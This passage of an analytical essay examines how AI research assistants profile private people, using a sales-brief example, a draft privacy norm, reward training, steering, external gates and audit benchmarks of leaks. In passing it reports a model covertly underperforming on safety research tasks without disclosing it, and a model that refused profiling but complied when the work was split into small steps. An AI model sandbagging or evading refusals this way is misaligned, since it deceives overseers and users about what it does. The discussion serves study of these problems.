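### Why silence wrongs the user

Suppose the assistant narrows the brief without telling Maya, and the brief mentions no lawsuits. There may be none, or the assistant may not have looked, or it may have found one and decided to leave it out. The brief looks the same in each case, and since Maya asked for everything, she will probably assume there are none.

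This is worse than an incomplete answer, because the assistant has led her to believe something it had no grounds for, and she can't correct a mistake she doesn't know about. The woman checking her date could be in danger if an assistant skipped the criminal records to protect his privacy and then reported that it had found nothing worrying.

Both developers object to this kind of silence. Askell and colleagues consider it dishonest to hand over a watered-down result while pretending it is complete. They also want Claude to tell users what it can't help with, even when it can't explain why, so that users can look elsewhere. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The model should mention that it can't answer in miles, because quietly switching to kilometres would mislead the user. Users are surely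 just as entitled to know when an assistant has left out court records.

But telling the user that something was left out can itself reveal private information about Okafor if the notice mentions a health matter. OpenAI's rule for content that local law forbids would do this, because it requires the model to name the type of information it removed. Naming the type is reasonable for a banned news story but not for an illness.

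The solution is to describe the search instead of the findings. The assistant can tell every seller that sales briefs don't cover health, family life or home addresses. This reveals nothing about Okafor, because Maya would read the same sentence if he were healthy and happily married. It works only if the sentence never varies, because if the assistant mentioned health only when it had found something, regular users would soon learn what the mention meant.

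The sentence also has to be true. The assistant should decide what it won't look for before it begins its research, because a carefully worded brief won't protect anyone if Maya can open the activity history and see that the assistant spent four minutes on a patient forum.

### A draft norm

A developer could put most of this into a short passage. The following illustrative draft, which doesn't come from any company's document, applies when a user asks for research on someone who isn't a public figure.

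1. Work to the user's purpose. If neither the request nor its setting suggests one, ask what the user hopes to learn, or assume an ordinary purpose and tell the user which one.
2. The more sensitive a fact is, the more directly the purpose must depend on it. Health, sexuality, religion, family life, personal finances and criminal history are all sensitive.
3. Prefer what the person or their employer published for outsiders. Don't use data brokers.
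4. Report what sources state. Don't infer sensitive facts, and label any other inference as an inference.
5. If the user has power over the person, as an employer or a landlord does, look only for facts that bear on the decision. Suggest that the user let the person respond to anything damaging.
6. Don't disclose a private home address, a person's current whereabouts or the name behind a pseudonym. Nobody can take these back, and no stated purpose changes this.
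7. Tell the user what the search covered, in words that would be the same whatever it found.

The ban on data brokers and points 6 and 7 are fixed rules. The others call for judgement.

For Maya, the norm produces roughly the same brief as the professional codes would. It includes Okafor's job history and his talk, and perhaps a labelled guess that he cares about how easily new software fits with the hospital's existing systems. It leaves out the illness, the divorce, the address and the guess about money. The norm doesn't settle whether the assistant should look for supplier lawsuits without being asked. Many sellers would want to know about a kickback claim, but an unproven accusation could seriously harm Okafor, and most purchasing managers have never faced one. It seems right for the assistant to search only if Maya asks, as long as it makes clear in the brief that it hasn't looked.

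On a first date, the woman's safety depends directly on whether the man has a record of violence, so point 2 lets the assistant look for convictions. This allows more than a strict reading of OpenAI's rule would. The assistant has to be careful about identity, since an innocent man with a common name could be mistaken for someone with a criminal record. It should also mention that many violent people have never been convicted.

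The norm fails her if he has given a false name, because point 6 forbids the assistant from finding out who is behind a pseudonym. The assistant can still check his story. If he claims to be a surgeon at a particular hospital and the hospital's public list of surgeons doesn't include him, the assistant can tell her so without finding out who he is. That may be enough for her to cancel.

An assistant can help a tenant who is about to pay a deposit find out whether the landlord owns the flat and whether former tenants have sued. The landlord's personal finances are sensitive, but some of them matter to the tenant, such as whether a bank is about to repossess the flat. The assistant could therefore report a repossession case against the landlord, but it shouldn't guess from a divorce that the landlord has money troubles.

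A difficulty arises if the landlord later keeps the deposit and the tenant wants to sue. The tenant may need an address for the court papers, and the landlord's home may be the only one. Point 6 blocks the search even though the purpose is good. The tenant can usually get the address another way. In England, for example, landlords have to give tenants an address for notices. But the block is still a nuisance for the tenant, who did nothing wrong.

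Requests from a former partner are the hardest case. If Okafor's former spouse openly asks where he lives now, the assistant declines. Declining is right if the former spouse is a stalker, but it will frustrate a parent who is owed child support. The assistant can refer that parent to a court or a lawyer, who can obtain the address under supervision.

If the former spouse lies and copies Maya's request, the norm still protects Okafor's home, but it doesn't stop the former spouse from learning where he works, and so where he will probably be on Thursday. The assistant could prevent this only by hiding the workplaces of ordinary professionals from everyone, which would end business research.

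Memory might help a little. According to Newsroom America, the October 2026 Model Spec has a new section on how the model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what people intend. An assistant that had heard for months about a user's bitter divorce from Okafor might notice that the "sales prospect" has the same name as the user's former husband, and could then treat the request with more suspicion. But users confide in an assistant partly because they don't expect it to use what they say against them, and anyone who does expect this can open a new account.

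### The case for rules

A rule makes the assistant predictable. If a developer's assistants never give out private home addresses, Okafor can know that without knowing who has searched for him, and Maya can know it before she asks. If an address turns up in a brief, anyone can see that the assistant broke the rule, whereas a bad case-by-case judgement is much harder to prove.

Fixed rules are also harder to get around by lying. If an assistant won't give out an address for any purpose, users gain nothing by inventing a purpose. Under case-by-case judgement, users who tell a convincing story get more than those who don't, which favours practised liars and, even among honest users, people who write well.

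A fixed rule can also work when a research assistant splits a task among several copies of itself, so that one reads a page and another writes the brief. The copy that extracts facts from a property record may not be told that the research is about a former spouse, so it can't judge whether the purpose is acceptable, but it can follow a rule against passing on home addresses. In the profiling experiments by Chen and colleagues, the one model that refused every request in its research mode complied almost every time when a tool gave it the work in small steps. OpenAI seems to have noticed the general problem, since Mowshowitz reports a new instruction that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action.

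In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues acknowledge that rules are more transparent, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate. They think rules make most sense when mistakes are very costly, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. A request for a private person's address seems to meet all three conditions, which is a good argument for a firmer rule on addresses than the constitution contains.

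### The case for judgement

Rules about privacy are easy to apply too widely. OpenAI evidently expects this, because each of its three examples includes a refusal marked as wrong. A model that has learned "protect people's privacy" may refuse to give out a mayor's office number or an estate agent's business line. Declining a request that the assistant should have helped with is called over-refusal, and it most hurts people with the least access to other sources, such as a tenant who can't afford an investigator.

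A rule can also be too narrow. An assistant could obey a ban on naming the writer of a pseudonymous post and still describe him in enough detail that Maya recognises him. Developers writing a list of forbidden facts won't anticipate every such description, or every new kind of profile that a vendor invents.

Judgement can also take account of morally relevant differences. A man's conviction for violence ten years ago is relevant to a woman going on a date with him, but not to a seller like Maya. A rule that treats the conviction as private would keep it from the woman, while one that treats it as public would expose the man to every seller who looks him up. The rule could list exceptions for people such as dates, tenants and carers, but the list would soon be long, and people could lie to qualify for any of them.

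The two approaches can largely be reconciled. OpenAI's rule already relies on judgement to decide what is private, and Anthropic could add a fixed rule or two without giving up its general approach. Developers still have to decide which facts belong under a fixed rule. They can consider how severe the possible harm is and whether honest users have another way to get what they need. Someone with a legitimate need for a home address can usually ask the person, write to them at work or go through a court, so a fixed rule burdens honest users relatively little. A woman meeting a stranger on Friday can't trust him to say whether he is violent, and she has no time to write to a dozen courthouses. The assistant should use judgement in her case, even though some people who lie about their reasons will also learn about criminal convictions.

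## Can the norm be trained into a model?

A developer that has chosen a norm for research into people still has to get its model to follow it. The easiest way is to include the norm in the instructions the model receives with every request. That may not be enough, since Chen and colleagues found that telling models not to profile private individuals hardly changed what they did. The alternative is to train the model, which means adjusting the numbers inside it until it follows the norm without a reminder.

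### From a written norm to behaviour

Developers can combine several techniques. Suppose the norm is the draft's rule against inferring sensitive facts.

1. Synthetic examples. Someone, usually another model, invents situations where the rule applies, such as a seller who wants a brief on a buyer whose divorce record is online. The developer can then train the model to imitate good answers. Real requests would be more realistic, but collecting and sharing them would expose the people in them.
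2. Ranked responses. The model writes two briefs, and a person or another model picks the better one. Picking is easier than writing a perfect brief. With enough of these choices, the developer can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which brief people would prefer.
3. Reasoning over a specification. The model reads the rule and works out how it applies before answering. The developer keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers and trains the model on it.
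4. Reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to one request, and a program or another model gives each a score, called the reward. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to write an ideal brief, but the model learns whatever the score happens to measure.

### A reward built from lists

In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Lan, Inan and colleagues first prompted models to reason about contextual integrity when deciding what to disclose, then used reinforcement learning to strengthen that reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), which describes the same work, starts from the view that models already know a lot about what is private and mainly need to reason better with that knowledge.

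The training data were about 700 synthetic examples, each with a list of information the task required and a list the answer should leave out. The reward went up with each required item in the answer and down with each restricted one. The training method compares each answer's reward with the average for the model's attempts at the same request, and reinforces only answers that score above that average.

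According to Papernotes' notes on *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, the paper used 590 examples for training, 66 for choosing the best version of the model and 73 for testing. For the smallest model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, training raised the share of answers that left out all the restricted information from 37.5% to 59.4%. The share that included all the required information also rose, from 35.9% to 43.7%, so the model didn't become less useful on this test. But only 26.6% of the trained model's answers did both, up from 4.7% before training.

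### Scoring three Okafor briefs

A simple reward of this kind can be worked through by hand. Suppose the developer decides that Maya needs four facts: Okafor's job history, what he said in his talk about comparing bids, which scheduling software the hospital uses now, and its latest announcement about staffing. Four others are inappropriate: the divorce, the illness, the home address and the guess about money. The reward is

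needed facts − (penalty weight × inappropriate facts).

The model writes three briefs. The full brief contains all eight facts. The careless brief leaves out the staffing announcement and mentions the illness. The cautious brief contains only the job history and the talk.

| Brief | Needed facts | Inappropriate facts | Reward at weight 0.25 | Reward at weight 0.5 | Reward at weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
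| Full | 4 | 4 | **3** | 2 | −4 |
| Careless | 3 | 1 | 2.75 | **2.5** | 1 |
| Cautious | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | **2** |

The full brief scores highest of the three if the weight is below one third, the careless brief if it is between one third and one, and the cautious brief if it is above one. A brief with just the four needed facts would score 4 at any weight, but training can only reinforce answers the model writes. If the model never writes that brief, the weight determines which of the flawed ones training reinforces.

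A middling weight is less of a compromise than it seems. At 0.5, the average reward is about 2.17 and only the careless brief scores higher, so training would push the model towards telling Maya about the illness. It would also push the model away from the cautious brief, which wrongs nobody, just as strongly as it would push it away from the full brief.

A very high weight causes a different problem. At a weight of 4, the careless brief scores −1, which is worse than a blank page, so a model that keeps making small slips might learn to write nothing. The developer could instead give each fact its own weight, so that revealing an illness lowers the score more than revealing a hobby, but would then have to decide how many useful facts offset revealing an illness. Perhaps no number would offset revealing a home address. In that case, the developer could apply a fixed rule that gives any brief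 with an address the lowest possible score.

### Replacing the lists with human judgement

The reward also depends on how a program recognises a fact. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) examined the lists that Lan and colleagues used and found that the program looked for exact strings of text. In 28 of 729 examples, the same string was on both the required and restricted lists. One hotel booking example required "250 attendees" under one heading and restricted it under another. About a tenth of the restricted entries had four characters or fewer, such as "john", and could match unrelated text.

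A more serious weakness is that the program misses paraphrases. If the restricted list contains "chronic illness" and the careless brief says that Okafor "has needed long-term treatment", the program does not flag it. The brief then scores 3 and beats the cautious one at every weight, even though Maya has still learned about the illness.

Tamber and colleagues replaced the lists with human judgements. They had models generate 1,350 scenarios in which an assistant was about to send a message or post something, each with two candidate versions of the text. They recruited 599 people, who marked whether each version leaked sensitive information or left out something useful, chose the better one and explained why. In one scenario, an aid worker wants to email a logistics officer a list of households that need rations. One version gives names, family sizes and registration numbers. The other adds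 the children's malnutrition measurements, which one annotator called a leak.

During training, a frozen copy of the original model compared new answers to the same scenario. It had access to the human judgements, so it could recognise a paraphrased leak. To stop the model being trained from protecting privacy by writing almost nothing, Tamber and colleagues deducted up to four points from answers less than half the average length of the two reference versions.

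They trained three small models, and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano had the best result. The share of its messages that leaked fell from 56.1% to 28.6%, and the share that left out something useful fell slightly, from 53.4% to 51.2%. When they trained the same model with Lan and colleagues' reward and data, leaks fell to 38.3% but omissions rose to 61.5%.

Usefulness did fall for the other models. Tamber and colleagues tested all three with and without a privacy reminder in the instructions, which makes six comparisons. The models left out useful information more often in five of them under the team's own reward and in all six under Lan and colleagues' reward. Qwen3-8B, for example, left out something useful in 48.8% of messages under the new reward, up from 41.2%. Lan and colleagues had found that usefulness improved, but they measured it against the same kind of list they had trained on.

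The results for usefulness were better on two older tests. On PrivacyLens, which also concerns what assistants send, Nemotron's leak rate fell from 49.3% to 38.3% and its helpfulness score rose from 1.91 to 2.06 out of 3. The two Qwen models also improved on both measures, though their leak rates fell by little more than two percentage points.

None of the trained models came close to the best large one. With only a privacy reminder, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 neither leaked nor left out anything useful in 70.7% of cases, compared with 33.7% for the trained Nemotron with the same reminder. GPT-5.5 still leaked in about one case in seven. It is hard to tell from small models how much the same training would improve a model that good.

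### Training on the law

In *Context Reasoner*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) took their norms from the GDPR, the EU's AI Act and HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy. They used 6,348 legal cases. In one, a bank sent advertising to a customer who had told it to use their data only to manage their credit card. The model had to decide whether the law permitted, prohibited or didn't cover what happened.

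DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, first generated reasoning about the training cases, and only the reasoning that passed a check on its relevance and verdict was kept. The smaller model, OpenThinker-7B, was trained to imitate this reasoning, then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

Accuracy rose from 79.7% to 87.4% after the imitation stage and to 88.3% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have helped even less than that 0.9-point gain suggests. Most of the gain came from the medical cases, and the percentages are consistent with a test that had only 43 medical cases, with the model getting one more right.

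The model's general knowledge didn't suffer; its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, rose from 68.4% to 70.5%. But Hu and colleagues tested how the model judges finished cases, so they didn't measure whether its briefs would be more or less useful. A model could correctly label the disclosure of Okafor's illness as unlawful and still disclose it when Maya asks for everything.

### Knowing the norm and following it

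Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, found a gap of this kind inside four small models. They wrote 500 pairs of scenarios, each pair placing the same fact in two different settings. In one pair, a doctor discusses a patient's depression with a specialist in one scenario and with friends at a dinner party in the other. They recorded each model's internal activity as it processed the scenarios and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell acceptable flows of information from unacceptable ones.

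The probe was almost perfect on scenarios like those it had learned from. On a separate set of privacy questions, it ranked an acceptable flow above an unacceptable one up to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It may have relied partly on wording, since a scenario that mentions both a diagnosis and a dinner party usually describes an unacceptable flow, but it did work on questions that Wang and colleagues hadn't written. Yet when Meta's Llama 3.1 played a person entrusted with others' private information, it leaked some in 42.5% of 200 conversations.

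Wang and colleagues then tried steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it writes and needs no retraining. They used their scenarios to extract separate directions for three of contextual integrity's five parameters: the type of information, the recipient and the transmission principle. Adding all three cut leaks in the role-plays to 0.5%. (The paper also gives this figure as 5%, but its reported 98.8% reduction fits the lower one.) On a separate set of 270 confidentiality scenarios, leaks fell from 24.1% to 2.6% with steering at half strength and to none at full strength. Steering was unpredictable in other set-ups. Using only the recipient direction raised leaks to 62.6%, and an older model, Llama 2, leaked more at full strength than with no steering.

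Wang and colleagues tested the steered Llama 3.1 on 200 ordinary instructions unrelated to privacy. At half strength, its helpfulness fell from 4.58 to 1.04 on a scale where 1 is the lowest score. At full strength, its answers also got the lowest score for coherence. A model that can't write a coherent answer is unlikely to leak much, so the low leak rates are weak evidence that steering produces discretion. Wang and colleagues call the loss of usefulness manageable and suggest gentler settings, but half strength was already one of their gentler settings. For now, the probe is more useful than the steering, because its results suggest that leaks don't come simply from the model's ignorance of the norm.

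### Controls outside the model

A developer can also leave the model as it is and check what it does. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, a small module that developers can add to an assistant. The module cut leaks by OpenAI's GPT-4o from 33% to 8%.

*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) adds a longer planning stage. Before the assistant acts, the planner lists what each recipient would receive and predicts what that recipient could infer by combining it with what they already know. In an early trial, for example, an agenda that mentioned "remediation actions" revealed a confidential audit to the manager under review. The planner then approves the plan, trims it, blocks it or asks the user.

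They tested this with six models on 986 sequences of office and personal tasks, and all six became less useful. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of sequences without a detected leak rose from 52.9% to 75.1%, and average usefulness fell from 0.970 to 0.942 out of 1. With DeepSeek V3.2, the share rose from 14.6% to 69.8%, but usefulness fell from 0.902 to 0.716.

Much of this loss brought no gain in privacy. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the planner caused 240 new failures to complete a task, and in 201 of them the model leaked nothing with or without the planner. Usually the plan had missed a detail the task needed. Planning also took nearly three times as much text and four times as long.

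PrivacyFlow still relies on a model's judgement, although in a separate stage. The part that carries out the plan receives the list of approved information as guidance, and nothing stops it from sending something else. The gate that Thornton and colleagues propose is stricter because it is ordinary software that reads the labels on an organisation's documents, and a model's judgement can't override it. In their test on a fictional clinic's records, the gate made the intended decision on all 2,520 combinations of person and document, and it reduced usefulness only by blocking what the policy forbade.

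That result depended on labels written by a person. When Thornton and colleagues had models write the labels instead, the models chose the right sensitivity category for 78% to 86% of documents, but the worst model got the list of permitted readers right for only 23%. Relabelling the same documents with the same request changed between 13 and 124 decisions. A developer therefore couldn't safely extend the gate to the open web by having a model label each page as the assistant finds it.

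Neither system has been tried on a search like Maya's, but their designs suggest what each could enforce.

| Step in the search | PrivacyFlow | A gate like Thornton and colleagues' |
|---|---|---|
| A query pairs Okafor's name with an illness | Could flag it as a leak to the search company, but couldn't stop it | Couldn't catch it, because it checks documents and not queries |
| A data broker's page appears in the results | Could leave it out of the plan | Could block every site on a list of brokers |
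| A patient's post appears on a general forum | Could recognise it, probably after reading it | Could block the whole forum or none of it, unless someone had labelled the post |
| The assistant guesses that he is short of money | Could predict the guess and remove it | Couldn't prevent it if the pages behind it were allowed |
| The user lies about the purpose | Might believe the lie | Would ignore it, but would need another way to establish the user's role |

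The gate suits the draft norm's ban on data brokers, because a list of brokers is short enough for people to maintain and no clever request can get round the gate. But the gate blocks every unlabelled page by default, which would leave Maya's assistant almost nothing to read. PrivacyFlow suits the ban on sensitive inferences, which no list of sites can enforce. A developer could use both, with the gate limiting which pages the assistant can read and the planner checking what it concludes.

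### Withholding facts and not looking for them

These training methods teach models to withhold data they already have. Lan and colleagues gave the model the restricted information. About 14% of Tamber and colleagues' scenarios included Google Search among the tools, but the assistant's searches were already part of the scenario, and training changed only its final message. Staab and colleagues let the assistant search a mailbox and calendar, but they counted only what information left it, so an assistant could read every private email in the mailbox and still get a perfect score.

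Several of the tests do show transfer. Training on synthetic examples reduced leaks on PrivacyLens, and steering carried over to scenarios from other researchers. But each new test was also about disclosure, so none shows that a model trained to leave Okafor's illness out of a message would stop looking for it. Wen and Li's experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would, because the models they told not to identify anyone had often already found the name in their search results.

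A developer could change the reward to cover the search. Suppose the model writes the cautious brief twice. The first time, it opens the divorce file and a data broker's page, and the second time it reads only the staff page and watches the talk. A reward based only on the text gives both attempts the same score. If the developer also took off half a point for each page the norm rules out, the first attempt would score 1 and the second would still score 2. The penalty should apply only when the search results made clear what the page was.

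A penalty on searching could also teach the assistant to do less research of every kind without saying so. The nearest evidence comes from coding tasks. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (November 2026) reported that its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when it took a task to be safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, although OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. If training gave Maya's assistant similar doubts about researching Okafor, she might get a thin brief and assume there was little to find.

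### Whose norms the labels record

The models in these experiments learned norms from very different sources. GPT-4 wrote the lists that Lan and colleagues used, so their models learned norms generated by another model rather than by people. Hu and colleagues' labels have more authority because they come from the law, but they don't cover norms outside it. *Reinforcing privacy reasoning in LLMs via normative simulacra from fiction* proposes taking norms from novels. Novels often show people passing on secrets they should have kept, but few cover what a software seller may know about a buyer.

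Tamber and colleagues have the best claim to have recorded human norms. They recruited annotators through Prolific, a website where people do research tasks for pay. The annotators were at least 21, had a university degree and spoke fluent English. They lived in more than 20 countries, but Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that the group doesn't represent the world's users.

Two annotators agreed about 78% of the time on whether a message leaked private information. They agreed nearly as often on whether it left something out, but because omissions were rare, this was only slightly better than chance. The labels are therefore a weaker guide to usefulness than to privacy, which may partly explain why training on them reduced leaks more reliably than omissions.

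Some of the norm also came from the researchers and their models. On the annotation form, the researchers instructed people to put privacy first when choosing between two messages. Annotators saw a pair only if three models had all flagged at least one of its messages as leaking private information. If all three classified repeating a public divorce record as harmless, no annotator would have had the chance to disagree.

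Averaging the labels hides real disagreements. If 60% of annotators would accept a line about Okafor's cycling and 40% would object, the model learns that the line is acceptable, and the objectors' reasons have no effect on the brief. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu would add that even a unanimous preference is only a starting point for deciding whether a flow of information is legitimate.

The annotators were also judging messages about invented people, so they had nothing at stake. A developer training an assistant to research people could ask purchasing managers to label briefs about purchasing managers, and tenants and landlords to label briefs about each other. These labelers would probably object to things that a paid stranger would let pass, and sellers like Maya would probably want to keep some of what the labelers wanted removed. The developer would still have to choose the penalty weight.

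## How could anyone check that assistants comply?

Suppose a developer trains its assistant on a norm like the draft and announces that the assistant's sales briefs no longer contain home addresses or guesses about people's health. Okafor can't check this, because he never sees a brief. Maya sees only her own, and it doesn't show what the assistant read and left out. Someone would have to test the assistant on many requests and record what it did each time.

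### What an audit has to record

| Record | Example from the Okafor search | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Queries issued | A search for his name with "divorce" | What the assistant went looking for, and what it told the search company |
| Pages opened | The data broker's listing | Collection that the brief doesn't show |
| Facts kept | A saved note that he may be ill | What could resurface next spring |
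| Facts delivered | The brief, and the list of people who can open it | Disclosure |
| Omissions disclosed | A sentence saying that the search didn't cover court records | Whether silence misled Maya |
| People confused with one another | Another cyclist's forum post under Okafor's name | False claims about him |

Software can log everything in the table except the last row. A visit to the patient forum looks the same in a log no matter who wrote the post, so the auditor has to know beforehand who wrote it. This is the main reason to test assistants on invented people.

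### Why reading the brief isn't enough

An auditor who read only briefs could not tell whether an assistant had opened the divorce file and left it out or had never opened it.

*AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much is missed by checking only an assistant's final output. It gave seven models 62 tasks for an invented user, Emma, whose email, calendar, contacts and files contained both routine and sensitive material. In one task, Emma asks her assistant to tell her manager that she is ill. The assistant has to check her calendar for meetings she will miss, and finds a fertility appointment there. Depending on the model, the final output leaked something private in 24% to 40% of the scenarios, but when the researchers examined every step, they found a violation in 82% to 94%.

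The second range overstates what the assistants did wrong, because most of the violations it counts were cases where Emma's own request revealed too much or a tool returned more than the task needed. The range also depends on an AI judge. For GPT-5, the judge found violations in 82% of scenarios, while a simple keyword search found them in 53%. Even 53% is well above the highest leak rate for final outputs.

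*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) isolates the assistant's own choices better, because in each of its 1,182 cases the agent could finish the task without seeing any off-limits data. For example, an agent that needed two laboratory results could request only those two fields or the patient's whole record, which included a home address. The researchers logged every tool call and counted a violation only if off-limits data came back. All ten agents over-collected. The smallest Llama model did so in 7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 52%. Agents that completed more tasks generally over-collected more.

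After each task, the team took away the agent's tools and asked it a follow-up question about the private information. GPT-5.1 had over-collected in about a fifth of cases, and in roughly four fifths of those it revealed some of the private information, either in its answer to the task or in its reply to the follow-up. So what Maya's assistant reads matters even if its brief leaves out private details, because she can always ask, "Anything else I should know about him?"

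Both tests used invented records from office tools. On the web, an assistant receives the whole page, so it can't get a case number from a court's website without the rest of the page. An audit of web research should therefore count only pages that the search results had already identified, as the training penalty on searching does.

Wang and Zhang (2026) also recorded both stages in *AgentPrivArena*. They ran five models on 389 tasks in working email, chat and calendar software, and traced whether each of 1,175 protected facts reached the model and whether the model then sent it out. They also built an auditor that checks messages before the assistant sends them, which cut the average leak rate from 46.8% to 17.8% with almost no loss of helpfulness. But the auditor never blocks the assistant's requests for records, so the assistant could still read Okafor's divorce file.

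### Tests of what assistants disclose

Other tests score only what an assistant passes on. Goel and Gurevych put 15 agents through 117 scenarios like the one with the office supplies list, and 12 of them leaked in more than half. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything it should have in 96.6% of scenarios but leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included everything in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. An audit that counted only leaks would favor assistants that refuse too much. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% of scenarios, partly because it declined 41.9% of the tasks, and it leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted.

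Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a larger test called AgentCIScope, with 936 tasks across 11 applications. In one task, a recruiter asks for an email updating a manager on job candidates, and an agent running GPT-6 Astra mentions an applicant's old misdemeanour. Like Okafor, the applicant is a non-principal who doesn't know this is happening. On average, the agents leaked credit card information 17.1% of the time and personal preferences 84.7% of the time.

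The same test shows why an auditor should repeat each request and test the whole product rather than the model alone. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, leaked on 32.5% of tasks in the first run and on 46.0% at least once in five runs. The same model in a different software framework leaked on 43.6% of tasks in the first run.

These results are useful mainly for ranking agents. They don't estimate how often Maya's assistant would leak in ordinary use, because Goel and Gurevych used a search program that favoured scenarios in which other models had leaked, and Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which a stand-in agent had leaked.

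*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 125 office scenarios, each normally with four facts to share and four to withhold. DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest violations but conveyed only 53.1% of the facts it should have shared. Models leaked more when writing to a superior than to staff. A separate model made up the tools' results during the test, and the scores covered only the final action.

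A request can also look harmless. In one task from *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a manager asks for a meeting about an employee's poor performance. The assistant is allowed to book it, but a descriptive title on the shared calendar would reveal the subject to the whole company. The test has 110 tasks, some of which cover risks other than privacy, such as destructive changes to files. GPT-6 Astra was safe on all five attempts in 72.7% of the tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was safe on all five in only 9.1%, although it was safe at least once in 51.8%, so one safe attempt is weak evidence that an assistant will be safe every time.

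Hussain and colleagues tested whether eight open models could recognise that information can concern several people. Six did so more than 90% of the time when asked directly, but most were much worse at naming the other people affected, which suggests an assistant might overlook Okafor's former spouse. The models only answered questions about 97 scenarios and took no actions. The correct answer to whether sharing was appropriate was always "no", so a model that objected to everything would have scored perfectly on that question.

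An assistant's behaviour may also depend on what other agents have written. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) gave 2,533 agents private human profiles and let them post on a simulated forum for 25 days. Replies leaked private information 12.8% of the time when the previous reply had leaked, and 1.6% of the time when it hadn't. The topic may explain part of this difference, since leaks were far more common in sections for introductions than in technical ones. But the effect is plausible, and an audit could test for it by placing colleagues' indiscreet briefs in the sales team's folder before the assistant writes a new brief.

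| Test | Covers collection | Covers disclosure | Tasks with a violation, from best to worst model or agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 82–94% at any step, 24–40% in the output |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, partly through follow-up questions | 7–52% over-collected |
| Wang and Zhang | Yes | Yes | 33–59% leaked without protection |
| Goel and Gurevych | No | Yes | 14–98% |
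| Guo and colleagues | No | Yes | 33–94% in one run |
| Fu and colleagues | No | Yes | 16–51% |
| Li and colleagues | No | Yes, with other harmful actions | 27–91% at least once in five attempts |
| Priyanshu and colleagues | No | Yes | Counted by post, not by task |
| Hussain and colleagues | No | No, only understanding | Not applicable |

### OpenAI's test of its own rules

OpenAI also publishes a test of whether its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 clauses. A model answers each one, and GPT-5 Thinking scores the answer from 1 to 7 using the Model Spec and a short marking guide. Only a 6 or a 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

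These figures show little about privacy. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals*, the instructions for running the test, it gives scores for five broad sections, none of them privacy. Outsiders can run the test on a single clause, but each clause has fewer than three conversations on average. A model that passed all three conversations on a privacy clause could still fail well over half of such requests. The public test also covers only text conversations, so no model in it looks anyone up on the web.

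Publishing the rules still helps outside auditors. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that publishing the intended behaviour lets people tell whether what a model does is a bug or a feature. *SpecEval* (2025), for example, is outside work that uses developers' published guidelines in this way. But Maya uses the whole product, which includes features such as memory, and OpenAI points out that the Model Spec describes only the model.

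### An audit of meeting research

A better audit would start with invented people. Suppose the auditors create 60, each with the same kinds of pages as Okafor: a staff page, a talk, an open account about a hobby, a divorce record, a data broker's listing and a patient's post that seems to fit. The auditors decide that half of these people wrote the post themselves and that strangers wrote the other half of the posts. Each person also has a namesake in another town. The auditors can then count every mistaken identity, which they couldn't do with real people without asking them about their health.

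A developer could put these pages on a private copy of the web. Outside researchers usually can't change where a commercial assistant searches, so they would have to use the live web. They should choose names that no real person seems to have, build their own imitation data broker and take everything down afterwards. But they would run the servers that hold the pages, so they could see most of the assistant's visits without the developer's help. They may miss some, since a search engine can supply text from a stored copy.

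For each invented person, the auditors send five requests that differ only in the user's purpose, for a total of 300. In four of them, the user is meeting the person for a sale, going on a first date with them, renting a flat from them, or considering them for a job. The fifth gives no purpose. Under the draft norm, the home address should never appear. The job history should always appear, and leaving it out counts as over-refusal. A conviction for violence should appear for the date but not for the sale.

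Matched requests also show how much more a user could learn by lying about their purpose. Suppose the assistant reveals more for one purpose than the other for ten people, and in nine of those cases it reveals more for the job than for the sale. If the purpose made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. The auditors can then check whether the extra facts are relevant to hiring, or whether anyone who types "job applicant" simply gets more.

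Raters should judge the doubtful facts, such as the hobby, but they don't need to vote on the fixed rules. They should come from several countries, because norms differ. In Sweden, for example, anyone can ask the tax authority for another person's declared income, which would seem outrageous in many other places. The auditors should publish the results by country, since an average could hide that nearly everyone in one country objected.

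AI models are a poor substitute for human raters, because one model playing several characters can't show what people in Lagos and Osaka would disagree about. Guo and colleagues had a model judge each protected fact as three characters, who worried about privacy a lot, somewhat and hardly at all, and kept only the facts that all three called private. A human reviewer agreed with 94.3% of these labels in a sample, but objected in some cases, such as when a hotel might reasonably know some of a guest's preferences.

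### Checking the automated judge

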